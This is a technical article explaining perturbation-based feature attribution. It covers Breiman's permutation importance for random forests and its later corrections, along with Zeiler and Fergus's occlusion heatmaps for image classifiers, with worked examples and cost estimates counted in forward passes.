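# Occlusion and permutation tests for finding the inputs a model relies on: cost, scale and use in software testing

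## How a perturbation test works and how its cost is counted

Occlusion and permutation tests show which parts of its input a trained machine-learning model relies on. The tester hides, replaces or shuffles part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output or the error changes. Leo Breiman shuffled data tables one column at a time in 2001, and Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across photographs in 2013. Both procedures are perturbation tests, and researchers now also run them on genome models, recommender systems and language models. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) give a typical reason for using one in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*: a pathologist who receives a tumour score from an image classifier needs to know which regions of the tissue contributed to it.

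For the purposes of the test, a trained model is a function f. It takes an input x, which consists of features, and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. A feature is whatever unit the tester removes: a table column, a pixel or a patch of pixels, a DNA base, a word, a sentence, a document. For a set of features S, the basic score is

score(S) = f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

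If the dog probability is 0.90 on the intact photograph and 0.35 with a grey square over the animal's head, the head's score is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. A positive score means the features in S raised the output, and a negative score means they lowered it.

The test replaces a feature's value because most models cannot run with a feature missing, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*. The value put in its place is called the replacement value. The model stays fixed throughout. Related methods that train a second model without the feature answer a different question, namely whether some model could manage without it. The tester needs only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals.

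### Local and global questions

The formula applies to one input, so it answers a local question, such as which parts of a photograph or which of a patient's values drove the output. A global question, such as whether the model needs the age column at all, concerns a whole dataset.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines a global explanation as the mean of the local ones over the data, or a similar aggregate. Signed scores can cancel out when averaged. If age raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it by as much for the other half, its average score is zero, although the model uses age for every patient. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which studies models that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, avoids this by taking absolute values before combining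 the scores into one figure per recording channel.

The other way is to measure the model's error over the dataset twice, once with the feature intact and once with its values shuffled between rows. The rise in error is the feature's permutation importance. It can differ from the averaged local scores, because a feature can change outputs a lot without making them more accurate. Covert and colleagues therefore separate global methods that measure lost accuracy from those that measure how far the outputs move from their original values. An auditor looking for a column the model should not be using would measure the change in outputs, while an engineer deciding which sensor to keep would measure the lost accuracy.

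### Four choices in every test

Every tester must choose the feature unit, the replacement value, which features to remove together, and which output to measure. Covert and colleagues sorted 26 published methods by three choices that cover most of these decisions: how a method removes features, what model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the results. They found that any combination of the three is possible. Their scheme leaves out the size of the feature unit, which can change the result just as much.

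Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered the same photograph with grey squares of several sizes and, for each size, laid a heatmap of the scores over the image. Only the bigger squares produced a heatmap that concentrated on the main subject. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods* describes the same trade-off for signals. Its test blanks out 50 time points of a channel at once and moves the window 25 points at a time. A much longer window would make the relevant stretch hard to locate, and a much shorter one might leave so much of a spread-out pattern intact that the output hardly changes.

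For the replacement value, testers have tried zeros, grey, averages, blur, values from other rows and fillings from a generative model. Some of these remove less than they seem to: a blurred mountain is still recognisably a mountain, as Covert and colleagues note. The filling also fixes what the score means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how much explanations depend on the point of comparison, and the basic formula behaves the same way. With 0 as the replacement for both features, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. Now let the replacement for x₁ be 1 and keep 0 for x₂. The score of x₁ drops to 0, and x₂ still scores 1. Model and input are the same in both cases, so a score without its replacement value is only half a result. (A photograph with a grey square in it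 is also an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, which raises doubts of its own.)

The tester may measure the change in a probability, in the raw score behind it, or in the error. If covering an ear lowers a classifier's probability for "dog" from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability changes by only 0.009, but the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chances for and against) fall from 6.9 to 4.6. Measuring the error also requires the correct answer. *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) divides an input field of velocities into four zones, sets one zone at a time to zero, and scores each by the rise in mean squared error. A negative score would mean that the model did better without the zone, which a test on the output alone could not reveal.

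### Why removing one feature at a time can miss reliance

Testers most often go wrong in choosing which features to remove together, because removing them one at a time takes the least computation. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either feature A or feature B is present, and both are present. A leave-one-out test, which removes one feature at a time and keeps all the others, gives each feature a score of 0 because the other keeps the output at 1, even though the model depends only on these two features. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so the pair scores 1.

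The example comes from *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), which used it to criticize the explanation methods of the time and proposed trying every subset of features instead. If both values are hidden, and 0 and 1 are equally likely for each, the OR has a 3/4 chance of being 1. Knowing that either value is 1 makes that result certain. The Shapley value, an averaging rule from game theory, splits the gain of 1/4 equally between the two features, giving each 1/8.

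Neural networks can behave in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes how to create this situation deliberately, using an optimisation that searches for two features, either of which alone brings a network's output to the same level as both together. According to that paper, a good explanation credits the two features equally. A leave-one-out test also scores them equally, but it gives both a score of zero.

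Real redundancy is rarely so complete, and when it is partial the test understates reliance but still detects some of it. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, trained a forecasting model on artificial data in which two features were noisy copies of one underlying signal. They compared the sum of the two features' leave-one-out scores with the loss from removing both. The sum was 50% of the joint loss when the correlation between the copies was 0.98, 42% at 0.80, and 84% at 0.20, though the last figure varied widely between runs. Simple arithmetic explains the 50% if the model roughly averages the two copies. Replacing one copy by its mean then shifts the forecast by half the signal, which adds a quarter as much squared error as losing the whole signal, so the two scores sum to half the joint loss.

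So a score of zero from a leave-one-out test shows only that the output did not change when that feature alone was replaced. The model may still use the feature. Leave-one-out scores can also overstate the features' combined effect. If a model computes x₁ × x₂ and its output is 1, replacing either feature with zero lowers the output by 1, so each feature scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

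Removing features in groups would catch both problems, but the number of possible groups grows very fast with the number of features. Covert and colleagues count d subsets for removing each of d features one at a time and 2^d for trying every combination. A photograph cut into 49 patches has 49 single removals, 1,176 pairs, and about 563 trillion subsets.

### Counting forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. It is a convenient unit of cost because the number of passes depends only on the test, while the time per pass depends on the model and the hardware. According to Danese and colleagues, occlusion with non-overlapping square patches of side w on an image of side L takes 1 + (L/w)² passes, including one for the unaltered image. Halving the side of the patch therefore roughly quadruples the number of passes.

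Testers often overlap the patches to get a smoother heatmap. If the patch moves s pixels at a time, it has (L − w)/s + 1 positions along each side. The figures below are for a 224×224 image and a 32-pixel patch, at an assumed 1,000 passes a second.

| Step between positions | Positions per side | Passes per image | Time for one image | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (no overlap) | 7 | 49 | 0.05 seconds | 41 minutes |
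| 8 pixels | 25 | 625 | 0.6 seconds | 8.7 hours |
| 1 pixel | 193 | 37,249 | 37 seconds | 21.6 days |

The table leaves out the pass on each unaltered image, which adds 50 seconds for the whole set. Even the finest step is manageable for a single photograph, but using a fine step on a large dataset increases the running time from an afternoon to three weeks. All these figures are for leave-one-out tests. Trying all subsets of the 49 patches for one image would take nearly 18,000 years at the same rate.

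Real speeds can be well above or below 1,000 passes a second. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), which covers the different task of tracing which generator made an image, reports that a small network processes 1,422 images a second when it scores one 64-pixel tile per image, and 367 when it scores 256 tiles. The forecaster that Zhao and colleagues tested was so small that one graphics card ran about 111,000 passes in 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. Large models are far slower. Because the passes are independent, ten machines can finish in about a tenth of the time, but the total number of passes and the electricity used stay the same.

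Tabular data takes less compute to test. Shuffling each of 20 columns once, over 10,000 rows, takes 200,000 model passes, plus 10,000 for the intact data. At 1,000 passes a second, the whole test takes three and a half minutes.

### The cheaper alternative: gradients

A gradient heatmap needs only a small fraction of this computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes, and software can compute it for every pixel at once, with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network's layers. Stefani and colleagues point out that the computation for pixel-by-pixel occlusion, unlike that for the gradient, grows with the number of pixels. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which is a common rule of thumb, heatmaps for the 50,000 images take two and a half minutes.

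The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an input, not the effect of removing it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the sums, so the second investment ranks higher. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, setting each to zero in turn gives scores of 105,000 and 10,000, and the first ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, and an investor could use the gradients to decide where to put additional money and the removal scores to see how much of the capital came from each investment.

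Ancona and colleagues show that the score for replacing a feature with zero equals the feature's value times the average gradient along the path from zero to that value. An ordinary gradient heatmap shows only the gradient at the end of that path, which can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey note that where f is locally flat, a feature can have a large effect on the prediction and still receive a gradient near zero. An occlusion test catches many such cases because it changes the feature by a large amount. It does not catch the OR case in Shrikumar and colleagues' network, where the gradient and the leave-one-out score are both zero for each input.

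Computing gradients also requires access to the model's internals and a function smooth enough to have slopes. A company that rents out a model over the internet may offer neither access nor gradients, and a word in a sentence can't be changed by a tiny amount. Perturbation tests work in both situations, which is much of the reason people still use them despite the computation they require.

### Fuzzing and verification

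The function f in the basic formula need not be a learned model. Covert and colleagues note that the same procedure can explain any function that accommodates missing inputs, and ordinary computer programs are functions too. Software engineers have two practices that rely on changing inputs and watching the output. Fuzzing automatically runs a program on many mutated inputs to find failures, such as a crash or a plainly wrong answer. Verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, for instance that no brightness change within given limits alters a classifier's label.

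Fuzzing and verification differ from occlusion in what the engineer wants to learn. An occlusion score measures how much the model's output changes. A fuzzing run produces a list of failing inputs, and even if the list is empty, untried inputs could still fail. The 32-pixel patch from the table holds 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 possible settings, so the number of ways to fill the patch has about 7,400 digits. An occlusion test tries one of them, usually plain grey, while a fuzzer might try a million. Verification has to cover them all, and because no computer could try each one, it uses a mathematical argument about the network's arithmetic.

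## 2001 to 2010: shuffling one variable at a time

Breiman proposed the shuffling test in *Random Forests* (2001) for one kind of model, the random forest, which combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Each tree sends a row of a table through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above a certain value, and makes a prediction at the end of the path. The forest then predicts the class chosen by the most trees. To make the trees differ, the algorithm trains each one on its own random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split.

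Drawing each tree's training rows with replacement picks some rows more than once and misses about a third of the data. The missed rows are the tree's out-of-bag examples. Because the tree wasn't trained on them, they can serve as its test set, so Breiman could measure the forest's error without setting any data aside.

### Breiman's procedure

The test starts from a trained forest and goes through the features (Breiman calls them variables) one at a time. For feature j, the steps are:

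1. Take one tree's out-of-bag rows and shuffle the values of feature j between them, leaving the other columns alone.
2. Run the altered rows down that tree and store its votes.
3. Do the same for all the other trees.
4. For each row, count the votes of the trees for which it was out of bag, and compare the winning class with the true one.

This gives an error rate e_j with feature j shuffled. If e_0 is the out-of-bag error on the intact data, Breiman's score is the percentage rise:

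importance(j) = 100 × (e_j − e_0) / e_0

Suppose one tree has eight out-of-bag rows and predicts that a borrower will repay a loan if their income is at least 30,000.

| Row | Income (thousands) | True outcome | Prediction | Shuffled income | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | default | default | 42 | repay (wrong) |
| 2 | 20 | default | default | 25 | default |
| 3 | 25 | repay | default (wrong) | 60 | repay |
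| 4 | 28 | default | default | 15 | default |
| 5 | 35 | repay | repay | 20 | default (wrong) |
| 6 | 42 | repay | repay | 50 | repay |
| 7 | 50 | repay | repay | 28 | default (wrong) |
| 8 | 60 | repay | repay | 35 | repay |

The tree makes one mistake on the intact rows and three on the shuffled ones, so its error rises from 12.5% to 37.5%, an increase of 200%. If the table also had an age column, shuffling it would not change the error because the tree does not split on age, so age would score 0.

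The tree gets row 3 right after the shuffle by luck, which has a large effect with so few rows. The error averaged over all possible shuffles would be 50%, but one shuffle in 14 leaves the tree with a single mistake, and income would then score 0. In a forest this mostly evens out, because every tree gets its own shuffle. With a single model, the tester has to repeat the shuffle and average the results.

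Later work usually takes the difference in error for each tree and averages it over all T trees, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) do in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*:

importance(j) = (1/T) × Σ (error of tree t with j shuffled − error of tree t)

A tree that never splits on feature j adds 0 to this sum.

### The voting and diabetes data

Breiman tried the test on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress. A forest of 1,000 trees predicted each member's party from their yes-or-no votes on 16 issues. Shuffling vote 4 tripled the error. Breiman then trained a new forest on vote 4 alone, and its error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes.

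Tripling an error of about 4% adds only some eight percentage points. For a forest that starts at 23%, the same eight points would be a rise of about 35%. Because Breiman's percentages are relative to the starting error, they are useful for ranking the features of one dataset but not for comparing datasets.

The diabetes data (768 people, 8 features) gave a less clear result. Variable 2 had the highest score by far, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. Breiman checked the ranking by training new forests on selected features, 100 times for each selection, with a random tenth of the rows held out for testing. Variable 2 alone gave an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% for all eight features. Adding variable 8 cut the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead cut it to 26.4%, even though variable 6 had the lower shuffling score.

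Breiman attributes this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two identical columns both predict the outcome well, the trees pick each about equally often. Shuffling either one then increases the error by about the same amount, so both look important, even though a forest that has one gains nothing from the other. Redundancy gave both features a score of zero in the earlier OR example, but in a forest many trees split on only one of the two copies, and those trees become less accurate when its values are shuffled.

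With enough copies, the scores do fall towards zero. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023) cites a prostate-cancer study by Efron in which different combinations of genes allowed the same prediction, so an individual gene could score low. This can happen because the score is averaged over all the trees. If a hundred genes are interchangeable, each appears in only a few trees, and the other trees add 0 to its score.

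### What the test costs and why it spread

For M features, N rows and R repeats of the shuffle, permutation importance takes

M × R × N predictions

plus N predictions on the intact data. Breiman's test on the voting data needed 16 × 435 = 6,960, each from the third or so of the trees for which the row was out of bag. The tester doesn't have to train anything again.

The shuffling test uses the existing forest, and each prediction only requires following a path down each tree. The alternative is to delete a feature, train a new forest and see how much worse it does. Breiman reports that a forest of 100 trees took 4.0 minutes to train on a 250 MHz Macintosh, using a zip-code dataset with 7,291 training rows and 256 features. At that speed, training 256 new forests, each without one feature, would take about 17 hours.

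The method particularly suited biologists, who often had thousands of genes and only a few dozen patients. Forests can handle tables with more columns than rows, and testing on out-of-bag rows means no patients have to be set aside for a test set. The scores also reflect features that matter only in combination. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) cites a genetics study in which forests detected interacting markers more efficiently than a standard test on one marker at a time. *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests* (Ishwaran, 2007) calls shuffling the most popular way to measure importance and describes a growing trend of using it to filter genomic data. The cost formula doesn't depend on trees, and engineers later applied the same shuffle to other models, including recommender systems.

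### Features with many categories

In 2007, Strobl and colleagues showed that a random forest's importance scores can be unreliable when some columns have many more categories than others. They generated tables of 120 rows with a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first simulations, none of the features was related to the outcome. Over 1,000 runs, the average permutation importance of every feature was correctly close to zero. But the scores of the 20-category feature varied the most, so in any single run it could look important, or harmful, by chance. Gini importance, which is computed during training from how well each feature's splits separate the classes, did worse because it favoured features with many categories even on average.

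This happens because a tree chooses each split by trying every way of dividing a feature's categories into two groups and keeping the best. Two categories allow one division, four allow 7, and twenty allow 524,287, so a useless 20-category feature has far more chances to look useful by luck. The trees then use it more often and closer to the root, the first split, where shuffling affects the most rows. Sampling with replacement makes this worse because duplicated rows strengthen accidental patterns.

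To address both causes, Strobl and colleagues select the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, and train each tree on 63.2% of the rows, drawn without replacement. In a second experiment, they made the two-category feature informative and counted how often it had the highest permutation importance of the five features.

| Chance of a "yes" in the two categories | Breiman's forest | Corrected forest |
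|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19.4% | 37.0% |
| 40% and 60% | 41.3% | 72.9% |
| 35% and 65% | 70.1% | 94.3% |
| 30% and 70% | 92.8% | 99.4% |

In the first row, Breiman's forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would be right 20% of the time. In the last row, the corrected forest also had a lower prediction error, 33.8% compared with 40.3%.

The correction doesn't require more predictions during the test, but it slows training. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, found the corrected software too slow for repeated runs on thousands of genes and went back to Breiman's version. Because the correction changes the forest rather than the test, it also can't help someone who has to examine a forest already in use.

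### Shuffling within groups of similar rows

Shuffling a column breaks its link with the outcome, but it also breaks any links with the other columns. Ramosaj and Pauly (2019), in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, proved that if the columns are independent and some technical conditions hold, a feature with no bearing on the outcome has an expected score of exactly zero. They also proved that, under these conditions, the expected score of a feature that matters approaches the right positive value as the data grow. If the features' effects add up and the error is squared error, that value is twice the variance of the feature's contribution. The factor of two arises because the original and shuffled values vary independently. Replacing the contribution with its average would add the variance only once.

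Columns in real data are rarely independent. Strobl and colleagues (2008) give the example of hospitals, where death rates rise with the rate of complications after surgery. The link arises because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both, so it disappears among patients who are equally ill. A random forest may still split on the complication rate as a stand-in for severity, and plain shuffling would then give it a high score.

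They shuffle a column only between rows that are similar in the related columns, so a hospital swaps complication rates only with hospitals whose patients are about as ill. For each tree, the procedure collects the values at which the tree splits the related columns, cuts the whole table into a grid at those values, and shuffles the column within each cell. The rest of the test stays the same.

Strobl and colleagues tested this on artificial data with twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Features 1 and 2, from the correlated group, had the same influence on the outcome as the independent features 5 and 6. Feature 4 was also in the correlated group but had no influence. Plain shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features. Shuffling within cells gave features 1 and 2 almost the same scores as 5 and 6. It also lowered feature 4's score, though the score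 stayed higher than that of an independent feature with no influence.

Whether the plain score for feature 4 was wrong depends on the question. If the model had been the true formula, shuffling feature 4 could not have changed any output, whatever its correlations. It scored high because the trees had split on it in place of features 1 and 2. As a description of what the forest relied on, the plain score was fair, and as a description of what drives the outcome, it was misleading. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2015), in *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature on Random Forests*, likewise call the high scores of merely correlated features "not outright wrong", since there is more than one concept of importance. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, later turned the choice into a setting that moves the score towards one concept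 or the other. (Plain shuffling of correlated columns also creates unrealistic rows, an objection that became prominent later.)

Shuffling within cells requires the same M × R × N predictions, plus building a grid for each feature in each tree. It can also make the scores noisier, since a row alone in its cell has no other row to swap values with. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus and colleagues, 2010) found that the conditional scores of strong independent features varied a great deal. When each split had several candidate features, these scores were also too high compared with those of equally strong correlated features, the reverse of the original problem. Because the grid comes from the trees' splits, a tester with another kind of model would need a different way to group the rows.

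### Telling real importance from chance

Even a useless feature often scores slightly above zero, and the score has no natural cutoff. Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowVIMP*, describe an Alzheimer's study that kept the 15 highest-scoring biomarkers. Such a rule always selects 15, even if none of them is related to the disease.

Breiman and Cutler suggested dividing the score by its standard error across the trees, but a tester can inflate the result by growing more trees. Growing four times as many trees leaves the average score about the same but halves the standard error, so the ratio doubles without any new data.

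Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, estimated the importance scores that chance alone would produce. They shuffled the outcome column, trained a new forest on the scrambled table, and recorded the importance of every feature. Repeating this many times gives each feature its own set of chance scores. In the simplest version, the p-value is the share of these scores that exceed the feature's real score. The test also corrects for the number of categories, because it compares a 20-category feature with its own erratic chance scores rather than those of a feature with fewer categories. The method even works for Gini importance.

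The drawback is that every repetition requires training a new forest. Altmann and colleagues recommended 50 to 100 repetitions for a version that fits a bell curve or similar distribution to the chance scores. Janitza and colleagues used 500 in their experiments and found that the bell-curve version was too conservative when there were thousands of genes, while counting the chance scores directly gave about the intended 5% of false alarms. In 2013, Hapfelmeier and Ulm proposed a test that needs even more computation. It shuffles one feature, trains a new forest, and repeats this 400 times for each feature.

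Janitza and colleagues found a way to avoid the repetitions. They split the rows into two halves, train a forest on each, and measure permutation importance on the other half. Each feature's score is the average of the two results. The scores of useless features should scatter evenly around zero, so the test mirrors the negative scores around zero, keeps any zeros, and uses the result as the chance distribution for all features. Separate halves are necessary because ordinary out-of-bag scores do not scatter evenly. With 100 features, using out-of-bag scores raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 10%.

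The table compares the amount of training for one of their datasets, which has 7,129 genes and 72 leukaemia patients.

| Test | What the tester shuffles | Forests to train |
|---|---|---|
| Breiman, no p-values | Each gene | 1 |
| Altmann and colleagues, 500 repeats | The outcome | 501 |
| Hapfelmeier and Ulm, 400 repeats | Each gene, before training | About 2.85 million |
| Janitza and colleagues | Each gene, in the opposite half | 2, each on half the patients |

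On five genomic datasets with simulated outcomes, the test that needs less computation found at least as many of the relevant genes as Altmann and colleagues' test. All the tests found few of these genes when there were thousands of genes to search, but did much better with 100.

The faster test needs many useless features. Janitza and colleagues advise checking the number of negative and zero scores when a table has fewer than 200 features, when the features are strongly correlated, or when many of them are likely to matter. Müller and colleagues note that this number also limits how small a nonzero p-value can be. If 3,000 genes score below zero, mirroring their scores gives 6,000 chance scores, and the smallest p-value above zero is 1/6,000, or about 0.00017. A tester who wants at most a 5% risk of any false alarm among 7,129 genes may need p-values below 0.000007.

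Müller and colleagues' method gets its chance scores from shuffled copies of the features. It adds a copy of every column to the table and reorders the rows of all the copies together, so the copies stay correlated with each other but lose their link to the outcome. To count as relevant, a feature must outscore the copies over many repetitions. In their simulations, the method detected relevant features at least as well as the older tests, but each repetition requires training a new forest on twice as many columns.

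## 2013 and 2014: Zeiler and Fergus slide a grey square over images

Shuffling suits tables because a column means the same thing in every row. Swapping a pixel's values between photographs reveals little, because the same position may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead covered part of a single photograph at a time. They wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises the object or relies on its surroundings. For example, a network could label most boats correctly just by detecting water.

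In 2012 a convolutional network cut the error in the ImageNet image-recognition competition to 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up, but researchers had little idea why such networks did so well.

### The network and the procedure

Zeiler and Fergus trained a similar network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. The network has eight layers and takes images of 224×224 pixels. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each one slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below. A filter's responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. (A "feature" here is a pattern the network computes, not a part of the input.) The next two layers combine the maps from layer 5, and the last layer gives a probability for each class.

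The occlusion test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the intact photograph and find the layer-5 feature map with the strongest response.
2. Cover part of the photograph with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Record the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activity in the feature map from step 1.
4. Move the square and repeat until it has covered every part of the photograph.

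Each of the three records is drawn as an image with one value per position of the square. The heatmap for the correct class shows the probability of that class with the square in place, not the drop from the original probability, so low values, drawn in blue, mark the regions that matter most.

### The three examples

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the version they published at a conference in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus show the results for three photographs.

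The first shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. Its strongest feature map responds to the dog's face, and covering the face lowers both the activity in that map and the probability of "Pomeranian". "Pomeranian" remains the most probable class for most positions of the square. When the square hides the face but not the ball, the most probable class becomes "tennis ball", which is reasonable given what is still visible. The heatmap of probabilities alone does not show this change.

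The correct class for the second photograph is "car wheel". The strongest feature map responds to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depends most on the wheel. In some positions, the square changes the model's answer to "racer", "cab" or "police van".

The third image contains several objects, and the correct class is "Afghan hound". The strongest feature map responds to faces, while the classifier is sensitive to the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain the mismatch by the classifier's use of many feature maps. Layer 5 has 256 of them, and the most active one may contribute little to the correct class. Someone who looked only at the strongest map would have wrongly concluded that the network recognised the car wheel by the text and the hound by faces.

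The network's answers were also the least stable for the hound. Depending on the square's position, the most probable class was one of ten, including "Irish setter", "fur coat", "academic gown" and "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) treats the confusion with "ice lolly" as a sign that the network needs further investigation. However, the highest mark on this photograph's probability scale is 0.25, while the scales for the other two reach 0.7 or more. When the leading class has such a low probability, a small change can put another class ahead, so the variety of answers may reflect the network's uncertainty more than any particular confusion.

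An early version of the paper included a fourth photograph, of an ambulance, which also appears in Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014). The front wheel produced the strongest feature map, but the output depended on many parts of the vehicle. The result was less tidy than the other three, and the conference version leaves it out.

### Hiding the same part of five dogs' faces

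The 2013 paper also used occlusion to test whether the network matches the same part across different photographs, such as one dog's left eye with another's. The network has no built-in mechanism for doing this. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the same part of the face in each. If the network treats left eyes alike, hiding them should change its internal values in a similar way in all five.

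For photograph i, let h_i be the list of values at some layer for the intact image, and h̃_i the list after the occlusion. The change is

ε_i = h_i − h̃_i

and the measure of disagreement between the photographs is

Δ = Σ H(sign(ε_i), sign(ε_j)), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ. Suppose hiding the left eye changes four values by (2, −1, 0, 3) in one photograph and by (1, −4, 0, −1) in another. The signs agree in the first three places and differ in the fourth, so the distance is 1 out of 4, or 0.25. The sizes of the changes don't matter. A lower score means the occlusion had a more consistent effect.

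Zeiler and Fergus report the scores as averages:

| Layer | Random parts hidden | Nose hidden | Left eye hidden | Right eye hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

If the scores are shares of the 9,216 values that layer 5 passes on, hiding the right eye produced different signs in about 620 of those values for an average pair of photographs, compared with about 990 for hiding random parts. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that layer 5 establishes some correspondence between parts. The evidence is clearer for the eyes than for the nose, whose range of scores overlaps with that of the random parts.

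At layer 7 the four scores are nearly equal. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be telling breeds apart, which would make them respond differently to each dog's eyes. Zeiler adds in the thesis that layer 7 is fully connected, so its values, unlike those of layer 5, no longer correspond to positions in the image.

The second explanation also raises a doubt about the layer-5 result. Dogs that face the camera tend to have their eyes in similar places, so hiding the eyes would disturb the same positions in the layer-5 maps, whereas random patches would disturb different ones. Some of the gap could therefore come from the location of the patch, even if the network did not treat eyes as a distinct part. Hiding one fixed spot in all five photographs, whatever it contained, would have helped to separate the two effects.

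The conference version omits this test, but other researchers soon studied the question in more detail. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) found that a network's internal values locate parts much more precisely than one would expect from the large image regions that feed into them. Those values also predicted the positions of marked points on objects better than conventional hand-designed image descriptions.

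### Checking the deconvolutional network

The paper's main subject is the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which produces an image of the pattern that activated a chosen feature map. Occlusion is a secondary method. Zeiler and Fergus run a photograph through the classifier and set all but one of the activations in a layer to zero. They then undo each layer's operations in reverse order until they reach the pixels.

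One of these operations, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so it cannot be undone exactly. The deconvnet approximates the inverse: it records the position of each largest value and puts the reconstructed value back there. It then sets negative values to zero and applies flipped versions of the layer's filters. Repeating these steps down to the first layer produces an image in which, for instance, a dog's face stands out.

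A deconvnet picture might look convincing and still be wrong about what activated the map. The grey square provided an independent check, because it changes the input and uses only the ordinary forward pass. If the picture shows the right region, covering that region should reduce the map's activity. Zeiler and Fergus saw a strong drop, and took it to validate their other deconvnet pictures too.

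The check is better evidence for the pattern's location than for its details. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out that the remembered positions come from the particular photograph, so the reconstruction does not directly show what the network has learned. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) finds that a deconvnet essentially recovers part of the input image, whatever the class. A crisp eye in the reconstruction may be there only because the photograph had one at that spot. Covering the region would lower the map's activity whether the map responded to the eye, the fur around it or the outline of the head.

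### How far three photographs go

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and does not use only the broad scene. The three examples support this for the photographs shown, since the output of a network that used only the background would not have changed so much when the square covered the object. Zeiler and Fergus do not estimate how often the same holds across ImageNet or explain how they chose the photographs.

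The test is also better at detecting reliance on an object than on its surroundings. One square can hide most of a dog's face but only a small part of a lawn. If any patch of grass is enough to suggest "dog", the visible grass keeps the probability up wherever the square goes, as in the OR example. The tester would have to hide the whole background at once to measure its influence.

Neither the thesis nor either version of the paper gives the size of the square, the distance it moves between positions or the exact shade of grey. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) calls the method a prime example of visualisation by changing the input, and describes the square as moving by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the sizes of the square and the step, which both affect the heatmap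 and the number of forward passes. Zeiler and Fergus also tried only one replacement colour, so their results cannot show how much of each drop came from the lost content and how much from the grey square. Later researchers took up this objection.

### Larger tests in 2014

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, gave the missing settings for their own version of the test. They covered part of each image with an 11×11 patch of random pixels and moved the patch 3 pixels at a time, which made about 5,000 altered copies per image. They recorded the activity of single units inside the network instead of the probability of a class. For each unit, they selected from a set of 200,000 images the ones that activated it most, centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them.

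This gave them the size of the region that actually affects a unit, which they compared with the largest region the network's design allows. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the two were close in the first pooling layer, at 17.8 and 19 pixels across. In the fifth, the measured region was only 72 pixels across, while the design allowed 195, which is most of the image.

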